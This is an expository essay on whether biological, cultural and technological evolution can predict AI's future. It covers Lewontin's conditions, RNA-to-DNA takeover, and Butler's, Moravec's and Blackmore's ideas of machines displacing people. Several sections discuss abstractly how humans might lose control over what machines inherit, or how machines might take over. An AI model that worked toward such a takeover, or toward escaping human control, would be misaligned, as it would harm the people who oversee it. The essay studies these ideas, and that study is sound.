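# Biological, social and technological evolution as analogies for the future of AI

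## What evolution requires and what displacement means

In biology, evolution is change in a population's inherited traits over generations. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained much of that change by natural selection: organisms differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Writers soon applied the idea beyond living things. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich trace predictions about machine evolution back to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and its inhabitants.

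Butler's successors often describe history as a series of tiers of evolution, each with its own way of storing, copying and selecting information. Genes form the oldest tier. Culture, meaning the ideas, skills and institutions that people learn from one another, is younger, and technology is usually the youngest. They often ask whether the newest tier will displace the older ones. The answer depends on what a process needs to count as evolution, and on what an older tier would have to lose to count as displaced.

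### Lewontin's conditions

The most cited statement of what natural selection needs is in *The Units of Selection* by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), which gives three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The population changes as long as all three principles hold.

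These principles do not refer to DNA or to life. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. He also left out the struggle over scarce resources that people associate with Darwin. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

His simplest case involved only molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutants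 to originals grows about 42,000-fold in an hour, for as long as the ingredients last. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, which illustrates that fitness always depends on the environment.

Lewontin later reworded the heredity condition, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why the change was needed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Suppose height runs in families and tall people have more children than short people in one generation, but height makes no difference to family size in the next. The population has become taller, even though fitness has not passed from parent to child. Godfrey-Smith therefore uses the version in which offspring resemble their parents in some trait that affects how many offspring they leave. He reads the conditions as sufficient only when other things are equal, since accidents of survival can cancel the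 expected change.

### Replicators and ways of inheriting

Richard Dawkins, the British biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene* (1976), based a rival account on the replicator, which is anything whose copies resemble it and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. Genes are the standard case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins gave replicators the basic properties of longevity, fecundity and fidelity of copying. The type is long-lived, though any one molecule may not be. In his view, organisms are not replicators because sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes. He called them vehicles, which carry replicators and help them multiply. He coined the word "meme" for a cultural replicator, such as a tune or a catchphrase.

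Evolution can occur without replicators, however. Godfrey-Smith argues that offspring need only be more like their parents than like randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. The child of two tall parents is a copy of neither, but height can still evolve. Biologists measure this resemblance as heritability, roughly the slope of the line that relates the offspring's trait to the average of the parents'. Any positive slope is enough, and exact copying is the special case in which the slope is 1. This matters for culture, where exact copying is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives the example of someone who tastes a sponge cake and then bakes one at home, who will probably not use the same recipe. But the less faithful the copying is, the stronger selection must be to preserve an improvement.

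Traits also spread by different routes. Human genes pass only from parents to offspring, which is vertical transmission. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two further routes for culture. In oblique transmission, people learn from members of the previous generation other than their parents, and in horizontal transmission they learn from their contemporaries. Horizontal transmission also occurs in biology. Bacteria commonly pass genes to one another, and Boudry and Friederich note that the same thing happens in plants and animals, sometimes across species. Horizontal transmission mixes traits between lineages that purely vertical inheritance would keep separate. It can also be much faster, because it does not require a birth.

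The remaining difference is where new variants come from. Genetic mutations arise regardless of what would help the organism, and selection sorts them afterwards. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, writing before Darwin, thought that organisms also passed on traits they had gained by using their organs. Biologists know of no general way for a body to write such gains into its genes, although some bacteria come close by storing fragments of attacking viruses in their own DNA, so that their descendants inherit the defence. In culture, people can pass on what they learn, as when a potter who finds a better glaze teaches it to an apprentice. They can also improve things by design, as when an engineer works out an improvement before anyone has built it. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary expect that future AI systems that evolve will both inherit acquired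 traits and improve by design.

A process that involves design can still meet Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith accepts that natural selection can act on variation that already tends in a useful direction, and he sees no theoretical reason to treat breeding by humans as a separate kind of process. But if engineers supply only good candidates, selection among them explains less of the result.

### Biological, cultural and technological evolution

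The peppered moth is a biological example in which selection has been measured. It has a pale form and a black form, which differ by variants of a single gene. Black moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot darkened the bark they rest on, and they have declined rapidly since about 1970. Sceptics doubted that birds were the cause, partly because earlier experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks. So the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 live moths over six years in a Cambridgeshire garden, at low densities and on resting places that he had seen wild moths use. He saw birds eat about a quarter of the moths that disappeared. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012) and estimated that the black moths' daily survival was 91% of the pale moths', with a 95% confidence interval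 of 84% to 97%. The pace of the black form's decline suggests a disadvantage of 10% to 20% per generation.

Darwin's own example of cultural evolution was language. Speakers have rival words for the same thing (variation), learners pick up words from other speakers (heredity), and shorter and easier forms tend to win more users (differences in fitness). Darwin insisted that this was literally natural selection.

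In 1970 Lewontin listed culture among the possible channels of inheritance, but in 1999 he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that culture contains nothing analogous to biological reproduction or selection, and that evolutionary accounts leave out power and the particular history of each society. The two positions are partly compatible, because a population of people can evolve through what children learn from their parents even if ideas do not form a population of their own. Ideas do lack a fixed rule of inheritance, since a religious belief may come from one preacher, two parents or a whole community. Most researchers on cultural evolution have responded by making a weaker claim. They track how the frequencies of traits change in a population and explain the changes by how people learn, without assuming that ideas copy themselves as genes do. The objection does not refute this weaker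 claim, but the claim also gives less justification for carrying predictions over from biology.

Technological evolution is change in artefacts through recombination, deliberate design and selective adoption. Boudry and Friederich observe that products on a market already meet the conditions for evolution: they vary, most descend from earlier products, and some lines continue because people buy them while others die out. Descent is better recorded for AI models. Developers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, often take an existing model and train it further for a new purpose, and the platform lists the parent model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these listings to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had eighteen direct offspring, only two of which had offspring of their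 own, yet its tree contained 147 models over five generations.

Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which is heredity in Godfrey-Smith's comparative sense. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because each child would change in its own direction. Instead, siblings tended to change in the same direction. For instance, 84% of the changes in licence ran the same way along a single ordering of licence types. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptive labels, not their inner workings, which could be more or less alike than the labels suggest. Differences in the number of offspring also don't show that a model's own features were the cause, since a famous maker would have a similar effect.

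A model can have more than one parent, because developers can merge two trained models by averaging their internal numerical settings. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to sexual reproduction. In his experiments, merged specialists outperformed all of their parents. Training a model on the output of a single parent corresponds to asexual reproduction, and rare abilities can disappear by chance in the process, much as rare surnames die out in a small village. Biologists call this loss genetic drift. It changes a population without selection, so evolution in a set of models is not by itself evidence of selection.

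### How fast a small advantage spreads

Much of the worry about newer tiers concerns speed, and a worked example shows where the speed comes from. Take a variant that makes up 0.1% of a large population and leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rival. There is one copy of the variant for every 999 of the rival, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.01. The variant reaches half the population when 1.01 multiplied by itself *t* times equals 999:

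*t* = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 generations.

This takes about 17,000 years at 25 years a generation, roughly the human pace, and about 13 years at one week a generation. The same formula gives the times for larger advantages.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 0.1% to half | At 25 years each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | about 17,000 years | about 13 years |
| 10% | 72 | about 1,800 years | about 17 months |
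| 100% | 10 | about 250 years | about 10 weeks |

The variant stays rare for most of that time. With a 1% advantage, it needs about 473 generations to reach a tenth of the population and only 221 more to reach half. If each generation lasts a week, the variant would still be a small minority after nine years and would need about four more to reach half.

An advantage of 1% is realistic for wild animals. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* puts the disadvantage of dark insects in a warming climate at 1% to 2%, which is towards the low end of measured values, though many others are similarly low. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's estimate for the rise of the black peppered moth was 33%.

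The arithmetic rests on assumptions that real cases often break. It holds the advantage constant, whereas the black moth's advantage reversed within a century or so. It also assumes faithful copying. If one copy in a hundred loses the variant each generation, growth is 1.01 times 0.99, or just under 1, and the variant doesn't spread. The population must be large and the variant already established, because by a standard approximation a single new copy with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of escaping early loss. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that nobody takes countermeasures, but people can pass a law or redesign a product within thirteen years, which is far too short a time for human genes to respond to anything.

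Godfrey-Smith describes a case in which every individual splits into exactly two, but one type does so daily and the other every second day. The faster type takes over simply because it reproduces sooner. This example covers only variants that compete for shares of one population. Two tiers of evolution need not compete in this way. Bacteria have reproduced far faster than animals for hundreds of millions of years without displacing them. A fast tier threatens a slow one only where both depend on something that one can take from the other.

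### Four outcomes for an older tier

Displacement occurs when an older form loses numbers, resources or control to a newer one. A form that dies out for unrelated reasons has not been displaced, even if something else later fills its place. A form can also lose one of the three without losing the others. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. Cattle are therefore very numerous, but they have almost no control over their own breeding.

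An older form may instead be incorporated into a newer one, surviving as a dependent part of it. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. They still carry some DNA of their own but can no longer live outside the cell. Whether this counts as success depends on whether one values the lineage's survival or its independence.

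Coexistence means that both forms persist and neither absorbs nor governs the other, as with animals and most of the bacteria around them.

Under continued control, the older form still decides how the newer one reproduces, as humans do with domesticated animals. Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, which is the usual biological test. House cats meet it only partly, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape this control become feral, and selection then comes from their environment. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios for AI, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Controlling reproduction does not guarantee safety, since breeders have deliberately produced fighting dogs and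 an army could deliberately breed AI weapons.

### Describing, predicting and judging

People use evolutionary analogies for three different jobs, and evidence that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

A process counts as evolution if it has variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Moths, words and AI models all meet these conditions to some degree, and the degree matters in later disputes.

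Knowing that AI systems evolve is little help in predicting what they will be like. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with dogs. A breed selected for meekness and a breed selected for aggression satisfy Lewontin's conditions equally well but end up with opposite temperaments. Forecasting what AI systems will be like also requires knowing who or what does the selecting, by which criteria, and how quickly the criteria can change.

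Judging an outcome good requires a moral premise that biology cannot supply. Many early forecasts about machines hid this gap because the forecasters believed that natural selection made life ever more perfect, so machines looked like the next step up. Biologists have since abandoned that view. For example, black moths spread while tree bark was sooty and declined once it was clean, but neither the black form nor the pale one was an advance on the other.

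## Machines as a new carrier of inheritance

Butler's forecast about machines was an early version of an idea that later writers applied to the origin of life and to human culture. In each version, a new medium of heredity develops within an old one, becomes useful to it and finally replaces it. In the best-supported example, DNA took over the storage of genetic information in early cells from a related molecule, RNA. But cells still cannot make or use DNA without RNA, so even in this example the new medium depends on the old one.

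### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he published a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He described machines as a new kingdom of nature, following the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and traced their descent from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day.

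Butler's account includes all three of Lewontin's conditions. Machines vary in design, and new ones keep features of old ones, including useless parts that reveal their ancestry. People select among them. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals.

This is domestication, but Butler expected the roles to reverse. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and more people spend their working lives tending them. Eventually, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. No machine has to intend this. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people for fuel, repairs and help with reproduction. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

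Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned advanced machines, answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. A scholar in the novel points out that red clover needs bumblebees to pollinate it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that machines likewise reproduce through people. The comparison shows that a lineage can persist while depending on another species, but it is little help in judging how much control people have over machines. Bees influence clover only through the flowers they visit, whereas engineers can redesign a machine or stop making it.

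Butler also put the opposite case in several pages of the novel, which he said in a later preface were based on a second newspaper article. Those pages describe machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On that view, some people are better equipped than others, but machines are not a second lineage that could take over.

### Crystals as the first genes

In *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982), the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith worked out how one medium of inheritance could replace another while trying to explain how life began. In modern cells, proteins copy DNA and DNA carries the instructions for proteins, so it is hard to see how either came first. Both are also difficult to make without a cell. Cairns-Smith therefore looked for a simpler first gene that life later discarded, as builders remove the scaffolding once a stone arch can stand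 by itself.

His preferred candidate was clay, which forms continuously as water weathers rock. Stewart and Erastova (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Layered Minerals in the Emergence and Preservation*, describe how he thought clay could copy itself. The whole takeover has six steps:

1. Clay crystals grow in layers. Each layer has irregularities, such as places where one kind of metal atom has replaced another.
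2. A new layer repeats the irregularities of the layer beneath it, and then the two separate. The pattern is the inherited information, and a new irregularity is a mutation.
3. Some patterns make crystals grow faster, split more readily or stay longer in a favourable place. Those patterns become more common.
4. Clay holds organic (carbon-based) molecules on its surface and speeds up reactions between them. Crystals that happen to produce helpful organic molecules leave more copies.
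5. Some of these molecules form long chains that can serve as templates for new chains. Two systems of heredity now exist side by side.
6. The chains take over more of the work until they no longer need the clay. In the summary given in *The Origin of Life*, a change in geochemical conditions may have released them from the mineral surface.

In this scheme, the organic chains build up their own information while they are still useful to the crystals, rather than inheriting the clay's, so the clay's patterns disappear with the clay.

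Experiments have not supported the hypothesis. The chemist Armin Weiss reported seeing clay replicate, but nobody could reproduce his result, and Stewart and Erastova add that experiments on other minerals found no lasting transfer of information from the original crystal. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* (Westall, Brack and colleagues, 2023) mentions the failure to reproduce Weiss's result and does not consider clay-based heredity further. Part of the motivation for the hypothesis has also weakened. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) reviews two decades of progress in making RNA's building blocks without living cells, and concludes that there is a strong case that the early Earth had a supply of RNA. Many researchers still think minerals helped life start by concentrating organic molecules and speeding up their reactions, but this would not require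 minerals to have had genes.

### How DNA took over from RNA

Modern cells store inherited information in DNA, copy parts of it into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins. RNA can also speed up chemical reactions, a job that proteins now mostly do. This led biologists to propose an "RNA world", an early stage of life in which RNA served as both gene and catalyst.

The strongest evidence is in the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in every cell, because the part that joins a protein's units together is made of RNA. *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA* adds RNase P, another catalyst found across living things, whose active part is also RNA. DNA looks like a modification of RNA. Lundin, Berggren and colleagues (2015) note in *The Origin and Evolution of Ribonucleotide Reduction* that living things can make new DNA building blocks from scratch only by converting RNA building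 blocks.

Higgs considers the case for an RNA world very strong, but finds it unclear why RNA prevailed over similar molecules and how it began to make proteins. No one has yet shown RNA that keeps copying itself. The closest result so far is in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), which describes an RNA catalyst only 45 units long. It can make both its complementary strand and a copy of itself, but the yield of each was about 0.2% after 72 days.

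Experiments also support the step from RNA to DNA. *Transitioning to DNA genomes in an RNA world* (Cojocaru and Unrau, 2017) discusses Biswajit Samanta and Gerald Joyce's finding that an RNA catalyst made to copy RNA could also copy short stretches of RNA into DNA. RNA, the older medium of inheritance, could therefore have produced DNA. Biologists disagree about why it did. *Viruses and cells intertwined since the dawn of evolution* describes one proposal, that viruses switched to DNA because cells had enzymes that destroyed RNA. *Pioneering role of RNA in the early evolution of life* sets out another, that early genes mixed the building blocks of both and that RNA and DNA took on different roles. On this view, there was no older medium for DNA to replace.

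Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015) simulated the takeover on a computer in *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*. Their model cells had RNA genes and RNA catalysts. The researchers gave DNA three advantages over RNA: its chains broke 100 times less often, it was twice as easy to use as a template, and copying it produced a tenth as many errors. Then they switched on a gene for a catalyst that turned RNA's building blocks into DNA's.

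When the new catalyst was highly active, the whole population died because DNA accumulated while the cells ran out of the RNA they needed for their working parts. At a twenty-fifth of that activity, DNA and RNA genes coexisted for a long time, until cells without the new gene began to outcompete the others because they kept all their building blocks for RNA. DNA prevailed only after the researchers made RNA a worse template. In another simulation with a larger set of genes, the cells could no longer survive without DNA, and removing any one of its three advantages was also fatal. The researchers assumed these advantages, so the simulation cannot establish that history went this way. It suggests that a takeover can be fragile and reversible at first and become permanent once the system has grown too complex for the old medium to support.

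DNA took over the storage of genetic information, but RNA kept much of its other work. Higgs explains that a strand of DNA can hold the sequence of a ribosome's RNA but will not work as a ribosome, because it folds into a different shape. He argues that life therefore cannot change the molecule that does its catalytic work without starting evolution again from scratch. Proteins became the main catalysts by evolving new functions rather than inheriting RNA's.

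### Moravec's takeover by machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, borrowed Cairns-Smith's term "genetic takeover" for his book *Mind Children* (1988). In his version, genes built brains that could learn from one another, and the resulting culture came to hold much of what each generation needs. Culture then produced machines, which do more each year to maintain it. Moravec argued that the new takeover will be complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next.

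He tied the forecast to computing power. He estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations per second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. By 2017 a graphics card that cost less than $1,000 could already perform more than 10 trillion arithmetic operations per second. But cheap computing power does not meet his conditions for a complete takeover, and machines still cannot maintain and reproduce their own hardware without people.

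Cairns-Smith's newcomers built up their own information, whereas Moravec expected machines to inherit ours. As Higgs points out, a stored sequence is not a working part, just as a library of books on surgery cannot operate on anyone. DNA cannot overcome this limit because its chemistry is fixed, but machines partly have. AI models trained on human writing now do some of the work it describes, such as writing software and proving theorems, though much less of the physical work.

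Moravec welcomed the prospect. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, and he suggested that people could join them by having their minds copied into computers piece by piece. That suggestion rests on his view that a person is a pattern of thought, not the body that carries it. Someone who rejects that view could accept his whole forecast and still regard the outcome as human extinction.

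### Memes and the third replicator

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins discussed memes, his term for cultural replicators, alongside Cairns-Smith's crystals. He suggested that patterns of information that can thrive in brains, books and computers might be starting a new takeover.

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore developed the idea furthest. In *The Meme Machine* (1999) she argued that memes had shaped human biology, because good imitators had an advantage and larger brains made people better at imitating. From 2008 she argued that a third replicator was joining genes and memes, namely digital information that machines copy, vary and select. For a time she called its units "temes", short for technological memes. She thought temes still needed people, but that machines able to build more machines could carry on even if the climate became unsuitable for human life.

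Her argument has the same problems as memetics, the study of memes. One is that memes have no clear units. For example, it is unclear whether Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is a meme or only its first four notes are. Blackmore replied that biologists also define genes in several ways and make progress anyway. But geneticists can count the variants at a known place on a chromosome, and students of memes have rarely had anything as definite to count. Computers help only a little, because a file has exact boundaries but the thing that spreads may be the file, a phrase in it or a style of writing.

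In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that one thing replicates another only if the original causes the copy, the copy resembles the original, and the information that makes them similar comes from the original. He imagined a chain of people who each glance at the previous person's drawing and then try to reproduce it. A meaningless scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star survives because each person recognises a star and draws one from what they already know. They are reconstructing the star, even though the results look like replicas. If most of culture works like this, its stability owes more to how human minds work than to faithful copying, and competition between memes explains less of it.

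Sperber's objection counts against memes as replicators but not against cultural evolution, because evolution does not need replicators. The objection also applies to only some of what machines do. When a computer copies a file, all the information in the copy comes from the original, so digital copying passes Sperber's test more clearly than almost anything people do. A language model that retells a story does not pass, because it combines the prompt with patterns from its training, much as Sperber's volunteers combined a glimpse of a star with their knowledge of stars. Digital culture therefore contains both exact copies and new variants.

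Critics also complained that memetics had produced few results. When its online journal closed in 2005, the researcher Bruce Edmonds concluded that the analogy with genes had helped researchers explain or predict very little that they could not without it.

Blackmore's criterion is easier to test, because it requires machines to copy, vary and select information. Machines have copied information for decades, and language models now vary it by producing new combinations of existing text, images and code. It is less clear that machines select it. Search engines rank pages and recommendation systems choose posts, but their owners tune both largely to what people click on and buy. Machines have also begun to evaluate other machines' work. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using principles that people wrote, and its choices guide further training.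 Some experiments with evolving software combine all three processes inside a computer, though the experimenters decide what the computer runs and for how long. Outside such experiments, machines now do much of the selecting by criteria that people still mostly set, which is close to Butler's picture of selection by usefulness.

### A model of memes in people and language models

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposes equations for memes that spread through people and language models together. These memes include phrases, ways of framing a story and patterns of instructions. The researchers argue that for most of history memes could persist only in human minds and institutions, which tied them to human abilities and interests. Language models can now recombine and reproduce memes very quickly and with few resources.

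The model tracks *x*, the share of all current text that one meme accounts for:

change in *x* = *x* × (*f* − average *f*) + gains by mutation − losses by mutation

Here *f* is the meme's fitness, meaning how readily it spreads. A meme with above-average fitness gains ground, and any meme can also turn into a similar one. How often it does so depends partly on how much exposure people and language models have had to it. Exposure, *E*, follows a second equation:

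change in *E* = α × (*N* × *x* − *E*)

*N* is the total rate at which people and models produce text, and α sets how quickly old exposure fades. Solé and colleagues assume α is larger for people, who favour recent things, than for language models, which retain old material longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 per month for people and 0.05 per month for language models, and that a new meme appears and keeps a constant share of all text. After a month, people's exposure has reached 63% of its eventual level, and the models' only 5%. If the meme disappears after both have reached the full level, a year later people's exposure has fallen to almost nothing, while the models keep 55% of theirs. Models would thus pick up new memes and lose old ones more slowly than people. The smooth curve is a simplification, since developers train models in batches and a released model may not change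 at all until the next version.

Solé and colleagues outline the equations but do not solve them or fit them to data. The equations have separate mutation terms for people and language models, but they do not separate fitness in the same way. They can therefore represent machines as a source of new variants, but they cannot distinguish a meme that spreads because people like it from one that spreads because machines select it. Blackmore's argument depends on that distinction. The equations also make a meme's mutations proportional to its current share of text, so they cannot represent a language model reviving a forgotten phrase from its training, although real models can repeat phrases that nobody has used for years.

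The paper also points to observed effects of language models on people, including more uniform language and reinforced delusions. These effects are evidence that machines influence human culture, but not that memes can persist without people, because people still write, read and pay for much of the text.

### What machines still need from people

Versions of the takeover idea differ on whether the new medium must survive alone. Cairns-Smith's chains had to leave the clay behind, and Moravec's machines have to manage without people. DNA took over from RNA but still depends on it. A growing bacterium contains several times as much RNA as DNA by weight and would die at once without the RNA. In that sense, RNA became part of the new system without becoming less abundant or less useful.

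RNA no longer determines what a cell's descendants inherit. If a cell makes a faulty RNA copy of a gene, the fault normally disappears when the copy breaks down, whereas a change in the DNA passes to the cell's descendants. By the same test, people keep control over what machines inherit as long as their decisions shape the next generation of machines. They could lose that control even while machines still needed millions of human workers, if those workers no longer had any say in what they built.

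Machines currently depend heavily on people, who mine the metals, build and run the chip factories, supply the electricity and replace hardware that fails. A trained AI model is easy to copy once a suitable computer exists, but making the computer takes a worldwide industry. Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would be as badly off without people as people would be without animals, or worse.

Solé and colleagues describe a related gap in agency, which they define as how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. A bacterium dies if it stops finding food, whereas people usually keep an AI system running whatever it does, and they can pause, copy or restart it without harming it. Its goals also come from outside the system. On this definition, today's AI systems have little agency even when they are very capable, though the gap would narrow if a system had to earn the money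 for its own electricity.

Machines' dependence on people gives people some protection, but less than Butler's kindly machines suggest. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, a new medium that used up the old one's materials too quickly destroyed them both. Machines that ruined the people who maintain them would fail in the same way, unless they had already found a substitute for those people. Machines would also need only a small part of humanity, such as the people who design chips and run power stations, and those people's usefulness would not protect the rest.

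People and machines also depend on each other. Machines need people to make them, much as clover needs bees to pollinate it. People could use that need as a threat because, unlike bees, they can agree to stop. But they would lose more by stopping as they come to rely on machines for food, money and medical care.

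## The major transitions in evolution and whether technology belongs on the list

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, lists eight events that helped to make some lineages so complex. Some were unions, in which two forms of life that had long depended on each other became one. The last event is the origin of human language, and no technology follows it. Biologists disagree about what the list should record. There is a fair case for adding AI if the list is about new ways of storing and passing on information, but a much weaker one if it is about new kinds of individual.

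### The list of 1995

| Before | After | Independent reproducers that became parts of a new unit |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Groups of molecules inside compartments | The molecules |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes | The genes |
| RNA as both gene and catalyst | DNA as gene, protein as catalyst | None |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus | Simple cells |
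| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Disputed |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Cells |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with non-reproducing castes, such as ants | Individual animals |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Disputed |

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined the transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes another feature of their scheme, which is that things that could reproduce independently before a transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit after it. A skin cell descends from organisms that lived alone, but it divides only inside a body, and its line dies with that body. The parts also tend to specialise, as when a honeybee queen lays the eggs and her daughters gather the food. Maynard Smith and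 Szathmáry did not claim that every transition has all these features.

Natural selection continues to act on the parts of a larger unit, so a part that multiplies at the expense of the whole can spread for a while, as cancer cells do in a body. The larger unit therefore lasts only if something limits competition among its parts, and much of the research on transitions is about what limits it.

Language is the last transition on the list because it is the most recent system of inheritance with no practical limit on what it can transmit. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls heredity limited if a system can pass on only a few types, and unlimited if the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that could ever carry them. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁶⁰, far more than the number of cells that have ever lived.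 Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 also give 10⁶⁰ sequences, though most of them are nonsense. Szathmáry adds that language lets unrelated people negotiate who does which job.

### The revision of 2015

Szathmáry's revised list has seven entries. He treated the origin of chromosomes as part of the origin of the first cells, and the origin of sex as part of the origin of complex cells. He argued that mating pairs do not become parts of anything larger or produce new mating pairs as offspring. He added the origin of plastids, the structures in which plants and algae capture sunlight. Plastids descend from a bacterium that entered complex cells long after the one that became mitochondria.

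He also adopted the biologist David Queller's 1997 distinction between fraternal and egalitarian transitions. In a fraternal transition, similar units join, such as the cells of one body. These cells are close relatives, so most of them can give up reproducing while a few make eggs or sperm for the rest. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unlike, as in a lichen, which combines a fungus with an alga. A fungus cannot produce algae, so both partners have to keep reproducing, and the union lasts only if neither outbreeds the other.

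Another new category is limited transitions, which have the usual features of a major transition but have not produced a great variety of descendants. About 60 million years ago, an ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much as the ancestors of plants had done, but its descendants have not diversified as plants did. Szathmáry thought some of these lineages might still diversify over the next few billion years.

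The biologist Eugene Koonin stresses in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (2016) that simpler forms of life still exist beside the more complex ones, so neither version of the list is a series of replacements. Adding AI to the list would therefore not imply that people will disappear, although it would not rule that out.

### How a bacterium became part of the cell

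Complex cells began as a union of at least two simple ones. The host belonged to the archaea, which look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Its partner was a bacterium whose descendants are the mitochondria. Biologists do not know how the bacterium got inside. The host may have swallowed it as prey and failed to digest it, or the two may have lived side by side, exchanging nutrients, until the host enclosed the bacterium. In 2015, Szathmáry found the evidence from evolutionary trees inconclusive and thought the picture was less clear than it had been twenty years earlier.

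The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Free-living bacteria usually have thousands, whereas human mitochondria have 37, only 13 of which code for proteins. A mitochondrion uses roughly a thousand kinds of protein, so it imports nearly all of them from the rest of the cell. Some of the missing genes disappeared because life inside the host made them unnecessary. Others moved to the nucleus, where the cell keeps most of its DNA. The mitochondrion still has a small loop of DNA and the equipment to read it, and it still extracts energy from food and multiplies by dividing. The host lost independence too, since very few complex cells can live without mitochondria. Szathmáry reports that every known candidate for a lineage that never had mitochondria either has them or has lost them.

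*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines an individual partly by how little conflict remains among its parts. Mitochondria have many opportunities for conflict because they multiply inside the cell. In baker's yeast, some defective mitochondrial DNA copies itself faster than the normal kind and takes over, even though cells that carry it grow slowly.

Selection between cells can limit such defects through a process that Szathmáry calls the stochastic corrector. Suppose a cell has ten mitochondria, five that work and five that are idle but divide faster. By the time the cell splits, it has eight working and twelve idle ones, and each daughter cell receives ten at random. The average daughter receives four that work, but about 32% receive five or more by chance. If those daughters multiply sufficiently faster than the rest, working mitochondria persist. The process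 depends on each cell having few mitochondria. With 1,000 per cell in the same proportions, practically no daughter would have as large a share of working mitochondria as its parent, and selection between cells would have almost no variation to act on.

The loss of genes restrains mitochondria more reliably, because they cannot copy their DNA without enzymes that the nucleus encodes. In most species, only one parent passes on mitochondria (the mother, in humans), so mitochondria from two families rarely compete in the same cell. But after more than a billion years together, the interests of mitochondria and their hosts still do not fully coincide. Inheritance through the mother creates a new conflict, since mitochondria in males leave no descendants. In many flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave more resources for seeds. Some of these plants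 have genes in the nucleus that restore pollen production.

### Two kinds of event on one list

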